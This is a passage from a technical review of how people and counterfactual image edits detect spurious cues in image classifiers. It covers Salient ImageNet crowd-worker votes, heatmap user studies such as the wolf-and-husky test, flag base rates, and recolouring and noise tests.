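The same formula, adapted for features that do belong to the object, also appears on pages about jays, a pineapple, a greyhound and a hoopskirt. The confidence rating is 5 in all 11 cases. The website doesn't identify workers, but these reasons probably came from one person. If so, that person's habits affected many panels, so the pages are less independent than they look.

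None of the workers who flagged a feature explained why a network might have learned to use it. For example, a worker who named the food on a plate did not add that people tend to photograph plates at mealtimes. The task did not require this, but a developer who wants to correct the training data would need to know the reason.

### Hedges and thresholds

Heatmaps seldom follow an object's outline, as many workers noted. One worker wrote that the red region for a breastplate was mainly on the object but did not cover it fully and spread slightly to the background. Another wrote that the region for a syringe overlapped "a lot with the background", but both workers still chose "main object".

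Workers seem to have applied different thresholds for how much of the red area had to be on the object. One or more workers only required the red to be "at least somewhat on the main object". When judging a hook, one worker chose "main object" although the red "focuses equally" on the object and the background, while another wanted more than half of the red to be on the hook.

The loosest of these thresholds is likely to miss spurious cues. In the Salient ImageNet entry for "gondola", four of the five workers said the red region was on a building. The fifth used the "at least somewhat" rule and voted for the boat. One of the four also chose "main object", which contradicted the reason they gave, so the feature counted as spurious by only one vote.

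A similar contradiction changed the result for one "bikini" feature. Two workers flagged hands and a child, and two others thought the heatmap was on the swimwear. The fifth said they were "extremely confident" that the highlighted area was the wearers' limbs, but chose "main object". The feature therefore counted as core by three votes to two, although three of the five workers described something other than a bikini.

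### Filler and misunderstandings

By a rough count, about 60 of the 335 reasons mention nothing in the pictures. A typical one, "Focus is on the main object", may be honest, but it gives no information beyond the vote itself. Other reasons suggest that the worker barely looked at the pictures. One person explained a "background" vote on bikinis with "It was really good and different", and another wrote that a ruddy turnstone, a shorebird, looked like a bridge and a bus, but both votes counted as much as any other.

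Some workers reused sentences from other tasks. For feature 1778, one worker called the focus on a breastplate "useful and relevant". The same sentence appears for "notebook", except that the focus is "right on the notebook dog", where "dog" is presumably left over from a task about dogs. Workers also used a stock phrase about the red being on the object's "body parts" for a moving van and an odometer, as well as for animals. These votes may well be right, since the other workers mostly agreed with them, but the reasons are poor evidence of how the workers decided.

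A few workers misunderstood what a heatmap is. One worker judging an ostrich believed that the red area was "a prediction of where a person might focus", but still answered correctly because the red was on the bird. Another worker mistakenly chose "background" for the miniskirt because the highlighted area did not cover the whole skirt, but a feature can be part of an object without covering all of it. That mistake could have changed the result, but three other workers also flagged the feature, which was enough for it to count as spurious.

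Workers' knowledge of the object also mattered. An odometer shows the distance a car has travelled, and a speedometer shows its speed. One worker flagged feature 1204 because they thought the heatmap was on the speedometer. Another described a meter that shows the mileage, which is an odometer, but still flagged the feature. The feature counted as core by three votes to two.

### Heatmaps and amplified pictures

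Singla and Feizi found more than 1,200 uses of the word "highlighted" in the reasons workers gave in the first study, but only 29 of "amplified". They conclude that workers relied far more on the heatmaps than on the amplified pictures. They had instructed workers to use the amplified pictures only when the heatmaps were unclear, which explains part of the difference. Many workers also copied the heading "highlighted visual attributes" into their reasons, which raises the first count, but hardly anyone copied the heading for the amplified pictures, though it was just as easy to copy.

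Only one of the 335 reasons mentions the amplified pictures. The worker who wrote it was judging the faces of people in cars, and noted that the pictures seemed to contain no seat belts. This was a good use of the pictures because it supported what the heatmap had suggested.

That workers overlooked these pictures matters especially for clothing, because the pictures were their best chance to distinguish a garment's colour from its fabric. With 45 seconds per task and a heatmap that already seemed clear, most workers had little reason to look further.

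### Sunglasses, suits and branches

Votes were usually closest when things touched or overlapped. On one "sunglasses" page, two workers chose "main object", two chose "separate object" and one chose "background". One worker saw red spots "mainly in the center of the faces", and another thought that more than half of the highlighted areas were on the sunglasses. Both descriptions could be accurate, since sunglasses sit in the middle of a face. The feature counted as spurious only because the rule combines "separate object" and "background" votes.

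Workers also voted three to two to flag a second "sunglasses" feature. One worker placed the red on the bridge of the glasses, sometimes extending to the nose, and another placed it mainly just below the bridge. The three who flagged the feature had confidence ratings of 2, 3 and 3, and the two who accepted it had 5 and 4. Weighting the votes by confidence would have made the feature core, by 9 points to 8, but would not have changed the result for any of the other eight pages with a three-to-two vote.

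Weighting by confidence might not have helped. The worker with the "bikini" contradiction reported a confidence of 5, as did several who wrote only filler. Some people may use higher numbers than others for the same level of confidence.

For "suit", the five workers disagreed about what the picture showed and what counts as part of a suit. Two saw a tie and flagged it, because a tie is not part of a suit. Two saw the suit's collar and accepted it. The fifth described the point where a shirt collar meets the knot of a tie, and chose "main object" although neither the shirt nor the tie is part of a suit in the narrow sense. The feature therefore counted as core by three votes to two. A stricter definition of "suit" alone might have reversed the result.

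Panels could also reach different verdicts on the same neural feature in similar settings. In the first study, workers flagged feature 660 for the bulbul, a songbird. For the jay, two workers flagged it, one because a "tree branch is not a part of bird". The other three saw the red on the bird's body, so the feature counted as core. The feature may respond to different things in the two sets of pictures, or it may respond to branches in both, in which case the second panel was wrong.

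### "Red" means the heatmap

About 150 of the 335 reasons contain the word "red", and almost all of them clearly refer to the heatmap overlay. One worker looking at parakeets for feature 675 wrote that the "red focus is on white bird". The meaning is less obvious in the Salient ImageNet entry for "robin", where a worker wrote that "the intensity of red color is high" on part of the object. This must refer to the heatmap rather than the bird's red breast, because nearly the same sentence appears for a Walker hound, a sticking plaster and a turnstone.

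The only doubtful case is the odometer, where a worker described a "red object" and identified it as the speedometer needle. The needle may have been red, or the overlay may have made it look red.

Searching these reasons for "red" to find flags about red clothing would therefore return mostly false hits. Searching for "blue" or "green" would avoid confusion with the heatmap's highest values, but not with its lower ones. A different overlay, such as an outline around the important region, would make it easier to tell what workers meant and leave the original colours visible.

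### No answer for colour

The three possible answers describe a location, so workers could not flag the colour of the labelled object itself. Singla and Feizi acknowledge a similar gap for gender and race.

The classifier may therefore have relied on colour for some garments that workers accepted as core. All five workers who judged "lab coat" chose "main object", and those who gave details named the coat's sides and pockets. Nobody mentioned that lab coats are usually white. The unit may respond to the cut of the coat, to white cloth or to both, and the votes would have been the same in each case.

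Workers could comment on colour or brightness only in the written reason. One person who judged feature 1358 for the giant panda noticed that the heatmaps were on the head, where white fur contrasts most with the black nose, ears and eyes. For feature 253, another worker thought the red in the heatmaps was on "the darker sections of the screen" of a laptop. Both chose "main object" with a confidence of 5, so their votes don't distinguish the two cases. Contrast is a reasonable thing to use to recognise a panda, but the link between laptops and dark screens could be an accident of which screens were dark in the photographs.

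The options work better when the garment belongs to a bystander or is worn with the labelled object. The clearest example is feature 1125 for "mortarboard", the flat square cap that students wear at graduation. All five workers chose "separate object". Two named a tie, one named the neck or tie, one mentioned shirts, and one described the upper chest of the person in the cap. Together they identified clothing as an irrelevant cue, the closest example in these pages to the red jacket.

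None of the five workers mentioned the colour of the tie or shirt, so the unit might respond to any collar and tie, or only to a dark tie against a white shirt. A similar panel could probably discover that the snowboard classifier used riders' jackets as a cue, but the developer would still not know whether the jackets had to be red.

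## How reliably people notice an irrelevant feature

The workers who flagged ties and shirts for "mortarboard" may well have been right, but nobody planted those cues, so there is no known answer to check them against. In controlled studies, experimenters use a classifier whose cues they already know, usually because they arranged the training pictures themselves. They can then measure a hit rate, the share of irrelevant cues that people notice, and a false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases in which people report a problem. Many studies measure something less direct, such as whether people would trust the classifier, which makes their results hard to compare.

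### Snow behind a husky

In the best-known example of people successfully noticing an irrelevant feature, a classifier used snow to tell wolves from huskies. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained it on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

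The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions, eight correct. The classifier got a wolf without snow and a husky in snow wrong. The students wrote down whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished the animals. They then saw the same pictures with explanations from LIME, the researchers' own method, and answered the questions again. LIME highlights the regions that count most towards a prediction. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background as a possible cue.

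| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Twelve students had suspected the snow from the predictions alone, though all the students also suggested other patterns. No comparison group just looked at the pictures twice, so part of the improvement could come from the second look. The study also had no classifier that ignored the snow, so it couldn't measure how often students would blame the snow wrongly. A student who always blames the background would have counted as correct in the final 93%.

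In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) repeated the wolf and husky test with a stricter measure. Participants had to predict the classifier's answers, which is difficult with a wrong theory of how it works. Each of the 242 participants saw only one kind of heatmap, or none. In each of three rounds, they studied five photographs with the classifier's answers and any heatmaps, then predicted its answers for seven new photographs without heatmaps. Half of the classifier's answers were wrong, so recognising the animal did not help.

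| Heatmap shown while learning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% |
| Conspicuous areas, unrelated to the classifier | 53.3% | 61.0% | 61.4% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 68.7% | 75.3% | 78.0% |
| Occlusion (effect of covering each area) | 71.0% | 75.7% | 78.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 77.6% | 85.7% | 84.1% |

People who had learned with Grad-CAM predicted about six of seven answers correctly, compared with four or five for people without heatmaps. The unrelated heatmaps gave no benefit, so the improvement didn't come just from seeing something colourful. This result gives stronger evidence than the original experiment did that heatmaps can reveal an irrelevant cue. But snow is an easy case because it covers a large area, lies outside the animal and has an obvious name.

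### When the answers look right

People can also judge a classifier by its answers and pay little attention to the heatmaps. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, 2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breeds and heatmaps, then rated whether they would recommend each classifier for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings for three of the five conditions.

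| Classifier | Gradient heatmaps | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants rejected the classifier trained on wrong labels most firmly, and they overwhelmingly gave its wrong predictions as the reason. They gave the same reason when the researchers reset part of a network or tested it on breeds it had never learned. For the classifier that relied on the background, most participants reported that the heatmap did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended the classifier anyway.

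Wrong labels are therefore a stronger warning than odd heatmaps, but a tester who looks only at photographs from the snowboard school would see mostly correct labels. The researchers caution that people may have relied on the labels because they could judge dog breeds themselves, and might use heatmaps more for an unfamiliar task.

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked 1,058 people to guess ages from photographs of faces. Some also saw the age predicted by a fairly accurate model, with or without a heatmap. The predictions stayed the same, but the heatmap was based on either that model, a second model trained on photographs whose background brightness depended on age, or random spots near the edge of the picture.

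| What participants saw | Average error | Rating of the heatmaps (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Face only | 10.0 years | |
| Face and prediction | 8.4 years | |
| Also the model's own heatmap | 8.0 years | 5.37 |
| Also a heatmap from the background-reliant model | 8.5 years | 5.05 |
| Also a random heatmap | 8.7 years | 4.71 |

Faulty heatmaps did not significantly change people's accuracy or how closely they followed the predictions. A few participants noticed the problem. One described the heatmaps as "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Another thought the model was bad at recognising faces but wrote that "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it".

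That participant made a sensible choice, because the predictions came from the better model. The experiment therefore shows that a strange heatmap rarely stops people from following a plausible answer, but not that they fail to notice the heatmap is strange. The high ratings are also ambiguous, since the question asked both how easy the explanations were to understand and whether they seemed reasonable. Participants could have rated a heatmap with a random blob on a wall highly because it was easy to understand, even if it didn't seem reasonable.

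*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies, each with 50 participants, that hid the names of the predicted classes so that people had to judge predictions by the explanations alone. In one study, participants saw a photograph of a bird with a Grad-CAM heatmap for the predicted species and decided whether the prediction was correct. They judged 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones to be correct.

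Participants doubted 32.8% of the wrong predictions and 27.6% of the correct ones. If half of all predictions were wrong, 54% of their doubts would be justified, compared with 50% by chance. They did somewhat better on ImageNet, which contains mostly everyday objects, doubting 44.8% of wrong predictions and 29.2% of correct ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that participants believed too many predictions because of confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that seems to support what one has just been told.

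Comparing explanations helped when the classifier had been right. Participants who saw heatmaps for four possible species side by side then picked the correct one 71.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When the classifier had been wrong, they picked the correct one only 26.4% of the time. These tests measure whether people can spot a wrong answer, which is different from spotting an irrelevant cue, because a heatmap for a wrong prediction may highlight exactly the right part of the bird.

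### Cues that nobody has mentioned

A developer who already suspects that a classifier relies on red jackets has an easier task than one who is asked only whether anything is wrong. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with 200 people. They told only one of two groups which irrelevant cues a classifier might be using.

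The researchers planted three kinds of cue: a short text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Each cue appeared with one class in training. To confirm that a classifier had learned a cue, they added it to pictures that lacked it and that the classifier had assigned to other classes, then counted how often the answer switched to the cue's class. They called a classifier defective if more than 85% of answers switched, and normal if fewer than 10% did for every cue.

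Participants rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale as in the 2020 study. Besides predictions, some saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, while others saw the training pictures that had most influenced a prediction, or TCAV scores. To use TCAV, someone collects example pictures of a concept, such as red jackets. A simple classifier finds the direction in the network's internal representation that separates those examples from other pictures, and the score measures how much moving in that direction changes the output for a class.

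| Median rating | Normal, not told | Normal, told | Defective, not told | Defective, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

None of the groups that weren't told about possible cues clearly rejected the defective classifier. Explanations lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, but a median of 3 could mean that everyone was undecided or that people were split. People who were told about possible cues but saw only predictions still rated it 4. The only group to reject it was told about the cues and also saw TCAV scores, which tested the suspected cue directly.

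Lack of expertise is unlikely to fully explain why people miss irrelevant features. The participants in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* included 30 machine-learning researchers, 21 practitioners and 50 others who knew the field well. About half of all participants had trained a model.

People miss irrelevant features partly because they check the wrong images or heatmaps. A heatmap can reveal a cue only if the image contains the cue and the heatmap explains the class linked to it. Only 5 of the 50 invented snowboard photographs from outside the school show a red jacket, so a developer who checked 20 of them would see about two red jackets. Heatmaps for the "no snowboard" answer would be even less useful. Someone who suspected jackets would check the school's archive first.

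Heatmaps can also mislead people who choose the right pictures, because they often highlight vivid features the classifier does not use. The researchers compared heatmaps of hand X-rays containing the tag with an ideal heatmap that marked only the tag. On a scale where identical images score 1, four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for a classifier that used the tag, and between 0.46 and 0.61 for one that didn't. For the blurred background, scores were only 0.13 to 0.21 even when the classifier used it. A faint colour cast over a whole photograph would probably behave more like the blur, and a red jacket more like the tag.

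An automatic search for cues might reduce the need to suspect a particular cue beforehand. The researchers tried ACE, which divides pictures into segments and tests each group of similar segments as a concept. The segmentation isolated the tag in only a quarter of the pictures and did not work for stripes and blur. A jacket might be easier to isolate than a blur because its outline is clearer, but somebody would still have to recognise that group of segments as irrelevant.

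Concept relevance propagation helped crowd workers who were judging a known irrelevant feature rather than searching for a new one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the conclusion that explanations are ineffective for unknown features, arguing that some may work. Its evidence is an automatic score that compares explanations from classifiers with and without the feature, a comparison people can't make when they have only one classifier.

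### Foxes, leaves and dog breeds

Even an accurate heatmap may cover the same place whichever answer the classifier gives. Colin and colleagues ran their prediction test again with 241 participants, using kit foxes and red foxes, two ImageNet classes that a ResNet-50 often confused. People without heatmaps predicted about 60% of the classifier's answers, and none of the six heatmap methods reliably improved on that.

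The researchers suspected that heatmaps were of limited help because they show where a classifier responds but not what it responds to. To test this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions looked in the two classes, and found that heatmaps helped less when the regions were more similar. In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) also concludes that heatmaps are enough to identify biases in simple settings but not in complex ones.

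By this reasoning, a red jacket beside a snowboard is like the snow behind the husky, because the highlighted region is separate from the object. A classifier that recognises coats by their redness is closer to the fox case, because the colour is on the coat itself.

Knowledge of the object also matters, though people don't always need it. In a third test by Colin and colleagues, 240 people learned to predict how a classifier would distinguish two plant families by their leaves. Few crowd workers have expert knowledge of plants, and the researchers had chosen families that people could not tell apart by leaf shape. In the second round, people who had seen gradient heatmaps correctly predicted 88.7% of the classifier's answers, compared with 76.8% for those who had not. The heatmaps highlighted veins and leaf edges, which gave people specific features to look for.

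Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, had 320 non-experts accept or reject a classifier's labels for ImageNet objects or dog breeds. They compared these people with an automatic rule that accepted a label whenever the classifier's confidence was high enough. On ordinary dog photographs, the rule was right 81.14% of the time. People who saw the confidence score, with or without a heatmap, did worse, and the researchers give 76.45% as the comparison. On ImageNet, people did better than the rule's 80.79%, reaching 84.79% with confidence scores alone and up to 88.77% with heatmaps.

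This is probably because most people recognise everyday objects but not 120 breeds of dog. People without heatmaps also did worse than the automatic rule on dogs, so the dog result does not prove that heatmaps were the cause. A test that included images altered to fool the classifier gives some separate evidence against heatmaps. In that test, people who used one heatmap method, Extremal Perturbation, averaged 56.67% on dogs, compared with 61.71% for people who saw only the confidence score. The difference for Grad-CAM was small enough to be due to chance.

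The ImageNet improvement may have come from the heatmaps helping people see the object in the picture rather than understand the classifier. One group saw heatmaps from a program that marks the most conspicuous object without using the classifier, and these gave a similar benefit.

The choice of heatmap method can matter as much as the viewer's knowledge. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues showed people only the parts of a picture that a heatmap method had selected, and asked them to name what the picture showed. Grad-CAM's selections were easy to interpret for indoor scenes and landscapes but not for objects. Another method, XRAI, had the opposite pattern. A method that shows a snowy slope clearly might therefore be a poor choice for a garment.

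### Finding a colour by comparing pictures

The experiment most similar to the clothing colour case used imaginary animals. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) generated pictures of two creatures, Peeky and Stretchy, which were built from eight blocks and differed in the position of their legs. Their body colour ranged from red to blue. Stretchies were more likely to be red and Peekies blue, but only when the leg position was ambiguous. This made the colour cue hard to see in the pictures but useful to the classifier. The shape of the blocks also varied with the legs, but it added no information in the ambiguous cases. Background colour was unrelated to leg position or block shape.

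Because the researchers could change one property at a time, they could measure how much each influenced the classifier.

| Property changed | Predictions that flipped | Share of the change in score that a straight line explains |
|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 93.3% |
| Body colour | 7.1% | 75.1% |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 30.7% |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.6% |

Changing the background flipped some predictions, but in no consistent direction. Changing the body from blue to red moved the score fairly consistently towards Stretchy. The researchers could therefore check participants' answers about colour against these effects, though relevance was somewhat a matter of degree. By this standard, a participant who called block shape irrelevant would be only slightly wrong.

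In the main study, 240 people rated each property as relevant or irrelevant to the classifier. One group saw a plain grid of 50 pictures, sorted into five columns from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy. Another saw counterfactuals, rows of pictures in which a creature gradually changed as its score rose. The third saw groups of example pictures with highlighted regions, where each group represented a concept the software had found in the network.

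Participants did worse with the concept explanations than with the plain grid of pictures sorted by the classifier's output. They did about as well with counterfactuals as with the grid overall, although they identified some properties more accurately with counterfactuals. Participants in an earlier 50-person study also struggled to find both biases with the grid. Still, the result suggests that a developer should sort the pictures by the classifier's output before trying more elaborate tools, because a column of red creatures might show that redness matters, which a single picture cannot do.

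Nguyen and colleagues also found that ordinary pictures could help people more than heatmaps. One group saw the three training pictures of the predicted class that most resembled the photograph. On dogs, this group scored 82.88% and was the only one to beat the automatic rule. Among 11 machine-learning experts tested on ImageNet, the six who saw similar pictures averaged 76.67% and the five who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps averaged 68.00%. These groups are too small to prove much on their own, but the difference is in the same direction as in the larger study.

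A grid of snowboard photographs would need more careful interpretation than a grid of imaginary creatures. Red jackets would fill the "very certain" column even if the classifier ignored them, because the jackets and boards usually occur together. The informative pictures are the 135 with a red jacket and no snowboard and the 85 with a snowboard and no red jacket. If the 135 scored higher than other pictures without a snowboard, the developer would have reason to suspect that the classifier was using the jacket.

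Carnemolla and colleagues asked 100 crowd workers to compare heatmaps with pictures generated by DEXTER. The workers reported seeing no similarity less often than they did for pictures from an older generator. They were matching pictures, so the study does not measure how often people notice irrelevant cues.

### What the participants had to decide

The results of these studies differ partly because participants were asked different questions. Trust ratings can fail to identify people who noticed the cue but didn't mind it. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that people judged a classifier fit for use even when they knew it was biased. In the husky experiment, three students still trusted the classifier after seeing the explanations, but only two had failed to name the snow, so at least one trusted it despite finding the flaw. The low rejection rates in both studies by Adebayo and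 colleagues may therefore understate how many participants noticed something odd.

Asking about each property separately avoids this problem but gives people a hint. A participant asked to rate "body colour" as relevant or irrelevant learns that colour might matter, much like the informed group in the 2022 study. Open questions are harder, so the result from Ribeiro and colleagues is more impressive than a similar score on a checklist would be. They asked students how they thought the classifier worked, without suggesting the background. The Salient ImageNet workers had a hint about location but none about colour.

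When asked what is important in an image, people may also point to the object itself. Müller and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which participants ranked 50 segments of each scene by their relevance to its classification. They put the main object first and largely left out the surroundings. A second group needed fewer segments to recognise the scenes when a heatmap method had ranked them than when the first group had, apparently because the method included more of the context. Raters with the same habit would be quick to flag a ski slope as irrelevant, even when it is fair evidence for the task.

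### How many flags are right

As with the panels of five workers, even accurate raters can produce many wrong flags when most features are core. Suppose 14 of 100 features are spurious, and raters catch 80% of them but wrongly flag 10% of the other 86. They would flag about 11 spurious features and 9 core ones.

| | Truly spurious | Truly core | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 11.2 | 8.6 | 19.8 |
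| Not flagged | 2.8 | 77.4 | 80.2 |
| Total | 14 | 86 | 100 |

About 57% of the flags (11.2 of 19.8) are correct. Only 3.5% of unflagged features are spurious, so an unflagged feature is much safer to rely on.

Reducing false alarms would raise the share of correct flags more than improving detection would. If raters caught every spurious feature but still wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, 62% of their flags would be correct. If they still caught only 80% of spurious features but halved their false alarm rate to 5%, 72% of their flags would be correct.

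Readers can also mistake the number of flags for the number of spurious features. If raters with the original rates had flagged 14 features in 100, roughly the share in Salient ImageNet, about six of the 100 would actually be spurious. The raters would have caught between four and five of those, so about a third of the flags would be correct.

The 80% and 10% are invented, and people may do far worse. If they flagged 32.8% of spurious features and 27.6% of the others, using the rates from the bird study in *HIVE*, only 16% of flags would be right when 14% of features are spurious, so a flag would carry almost no information. Participants in that study judged predictions rather than features, so their rates suggest how low accuracy can go but don't estimate it for people rating heatmaps.

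A developer can estimate the false-alarm rate by mixing in cases with known answers. These could come from a second classifier trained on photographs in which red jackets are equally common with and without snowboards, once a test has confirmed that it ignores the jackets. The estimate is imprecise when there are few such cases. For example, if raters wrongly flagged 10 of 100, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5.5% to 17.5%. If the hit rate were still 80%, between 43% and 70% of flags would be correct.

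## Testing whether a flagged feature changes the prediction

A rater who flags a red jacket is claiming both that the classifier uses the jacket and that it shouldn't. From a heatmap, the rater can only guess whether the classifier uses the jacket, but an experiment can show whether it does.

*Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) illustrates the principle with a hiring study. Researchers sent faculty members identical applications for a lab manager's job under the name John or Jennifer, and the faculty favoured the male applicant. Because only the name differed, it must have caused the preference. The equivalent for the snowboard classifier is a pair of photographs that differ only in the colour of the jacket.

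### Turning the jacket blue

Suppose the developer collects 200 new photographs of snowboarders in red jackets, and the classifier labels 188 of them correctly. The developer then recolours each jacket blue and runs the classifier again. As a control, the developer tints a jacket-sized area of snow in each original photograph.

| Version of the 200 photographs | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| As taken | 188 | 94% |
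| Jacket turned blue | 150 | 75% |
| Equal area of snow tinted | 184 | 92% |

The blue jackets lower accuracy by 19 percentage points. Almost any edit might lower accuracy a little, though, and tinting the snow lowers it by 2 points. Subtracting those 2 points leaves a net effect of 17 points for the jacket's colour.

With only 200 photographs, that figure is approximate. If the classifier gets 36 pictures right only with the tinted snow and 2 right only with the blue jacket, the true effect plausibly lies between 11 and 23 points.

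Tinting the snow is an imperfect control because it leaves the rider unchanged. The developer could also use the same tool to repaint each jacket in its original red. If accuracy fell, the tool would be damaging the picture in some way unrelated to colour. It would also help to try green, yellow and black as well as blue, because the classifier might have learned to associate blue jackets with skiers. Accuracy would then drop because of the blue rather than the loss of red.

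A feature can also affect the prediction without changing accuracy. If the probability of "snowboard" falls from 0.99 to 0.55, the answer is still right, so the developer should record the change in probability as well as accuracy.

The test can miss a cue when another cue is enough to produce the same answer. If snow and a red jacket are each enough for the answer "snowboard", recolouring only the jacket won't change the answer. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, address this by erasing sets of concepts from a classifier's internal representation. They search for the smallest sets that change the answer when erased, and the smallest sets that are enough to preserve it. For some pictures of deer, "forest" alone was enough to preserve the answer, while for some pictures of ships, two concepts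 had to be erased together to change it. The method needs no image editor, but erasing one concept can alter the strength of others, so erasing "red" might also weaken "jacket".

### Making other jackets red

The reverse edit starts with 200 photographs of people on snow who have no snowboard and whose jackets are not red. Suppose the classifier wrongly answers "snowboard" for 10 of the original photographs, 46 after the developer turns the jackets red, and 14 after the developer tints the snow instead. Turning the jackets red then produces 32 more false alarms than tinting the snow, a difference of 16 percentage points.

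Turning jackets blue shows how often the classifier depends on red to recognise a real board, and turning them red shows how often red makes it detect a board that isn't there. If the board is usually enough by itself, the blue edit will have little effect, even though a red jacket can still cause false alarms. If both edits have an effect, it is hard to argue that the classifier is merely reacting to unfamiliar jackets.

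### When the editing tool changes more than the colour

The safest way to recolour an image is by arithmetic. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026) describes a coloured version of Fashion-MNIST, made by multiplying each greyscale image by separate factors for red, green and blue. This kept the shapes the same, and only the red factor differed systematically between the two groups of items.

To change the jacket's colour in a photograph, the developer also needs an outline of the jacket. They could then swap the red and blue values inside it, so that a pixel with red, green and blue values of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 becomes 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. This keeps the folds and shadows but makes the jacket darker. The pixel's perceived brightness falls from about 0.25 to 0.15, using the usual weights of 0.21 for red, 0.72 for green and 0.07 for blue. Networks readily learn to use lightness, so a classifier could be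 responding to that difference, and the developer should match the brightness too.

Editors that follow a written instruction such as "make the jacket blue" are easier to use but harder to control. In *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) found that changing an object's colour also slightly changed details around it, which they call "edits leakage". *Recolour What Matters* (2026) reports shifts in saturation, flaws along boundaries and colours that don't match the requested hue. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) describes experiments in which replacing a word with a synonym could make an edit succeed or fail, and edits often altered the background heavily.

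An editing model's learned associations are more dangerous than random flaws. If its training photographs often showed red jackets at ski schools, the model might also make the slope look more like a ski school when it turns a jacket red. *Pinpoint Counterfactuals* (2024) describes this problem in edits that change a person's apparent gender or ethnicity but also alter clothing, pose and setting. It is then unclear whether the classifier or the editing model is biased. *Beyond Target Scores* (2026), a study of medical images, warns against treating edited pictures as true counterfactuals when the target attribute is correlated with others.

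Yin and colleagues keep each edit within an outline of the object and discard poor results. Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, check edits automatically, accepting one if it changes more than 10% of the pixels inside the target's outline and fewer than 30% of those outside. They retry each failed edit once, which fixes about a fifth of the failures, and exclude the rest.

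Those limits are too loose for a test of clothing colour. If a jacket covers 10% of the picture, an edit could alter almost 27% of the picture outside the jacket and still pass. A developer can be stricter by pasting only the edited jacket into the original photograph, which leaves the seam as the only concern.

### Adding noise to a region

Singla and Feizi tested the features that crowd workers had labelled by adding random noise to the highlighted regions:

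noisy picture = x + σ(z ⊙ m)

Here x is the picture and m is the neural activation map, with values from 0 to 1. The noise z contains one random number for each pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each random number by the map's value at that point, and σ sets the overall strength of the noise. With σ at 0.25 and a random draw of −1, a pixel value of 0.80 falls to 0.55 where the map is 1, but only to 0.775 where the map is 0.1.

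They added noise to the region instead of blacking it out because a classifier may react to the black patch itself. Weak noise also leaves the content visible, which helps when the map is inaccurate.

Core accuracy is the accuracy a classifier keeps when noise covers the spurious regions. For a picture with several spurious maps, the researchers merge them into one map s by taking the highest value at each point. For a class i with a set Dᵢ of such pictures,

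core accuracy(i) = (1/|Dᵢ|) × Σ 1[h(x + σ(z ⊙ s)) = i]

where h is the classifier and the bracket counts 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The overall figure is the average across classes. It is only as complete as the labels, because noise never reaches a spurious feature that the workers missed.

The clearest result was for the class "drake", a male duck, which a standard ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of the time. Adding noise to either of the two spurious features, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, or 27 of the 65 pictures in each test. Adding noise to any of the three core features, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points, or 3 pictures. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on at least one spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on at least one core feature.

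The drake was an extreme case. Averaged over classes, noise in spurious and core regions lowered accuracy by similar amounts in all four models tested. *Spurious Features Everywhere* treats this as a weakness of the noise test, because it leaves unclear whether the flagged features could trigger a wrong answer. Singla and Feizi conclude that nothing in ordinary training makes a classifier distinguish the two kinds of region.

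Larger regions also receive more noise in total. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, therefore repeated their tests with the total amount of noise held equal, and got similar results. They used outlines that people had drawn around objects in about 26,000 pictures, and compared accuracy with noise on the object (a_fg) and on the background (a_bg):

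relative foreground sensitivity = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā))

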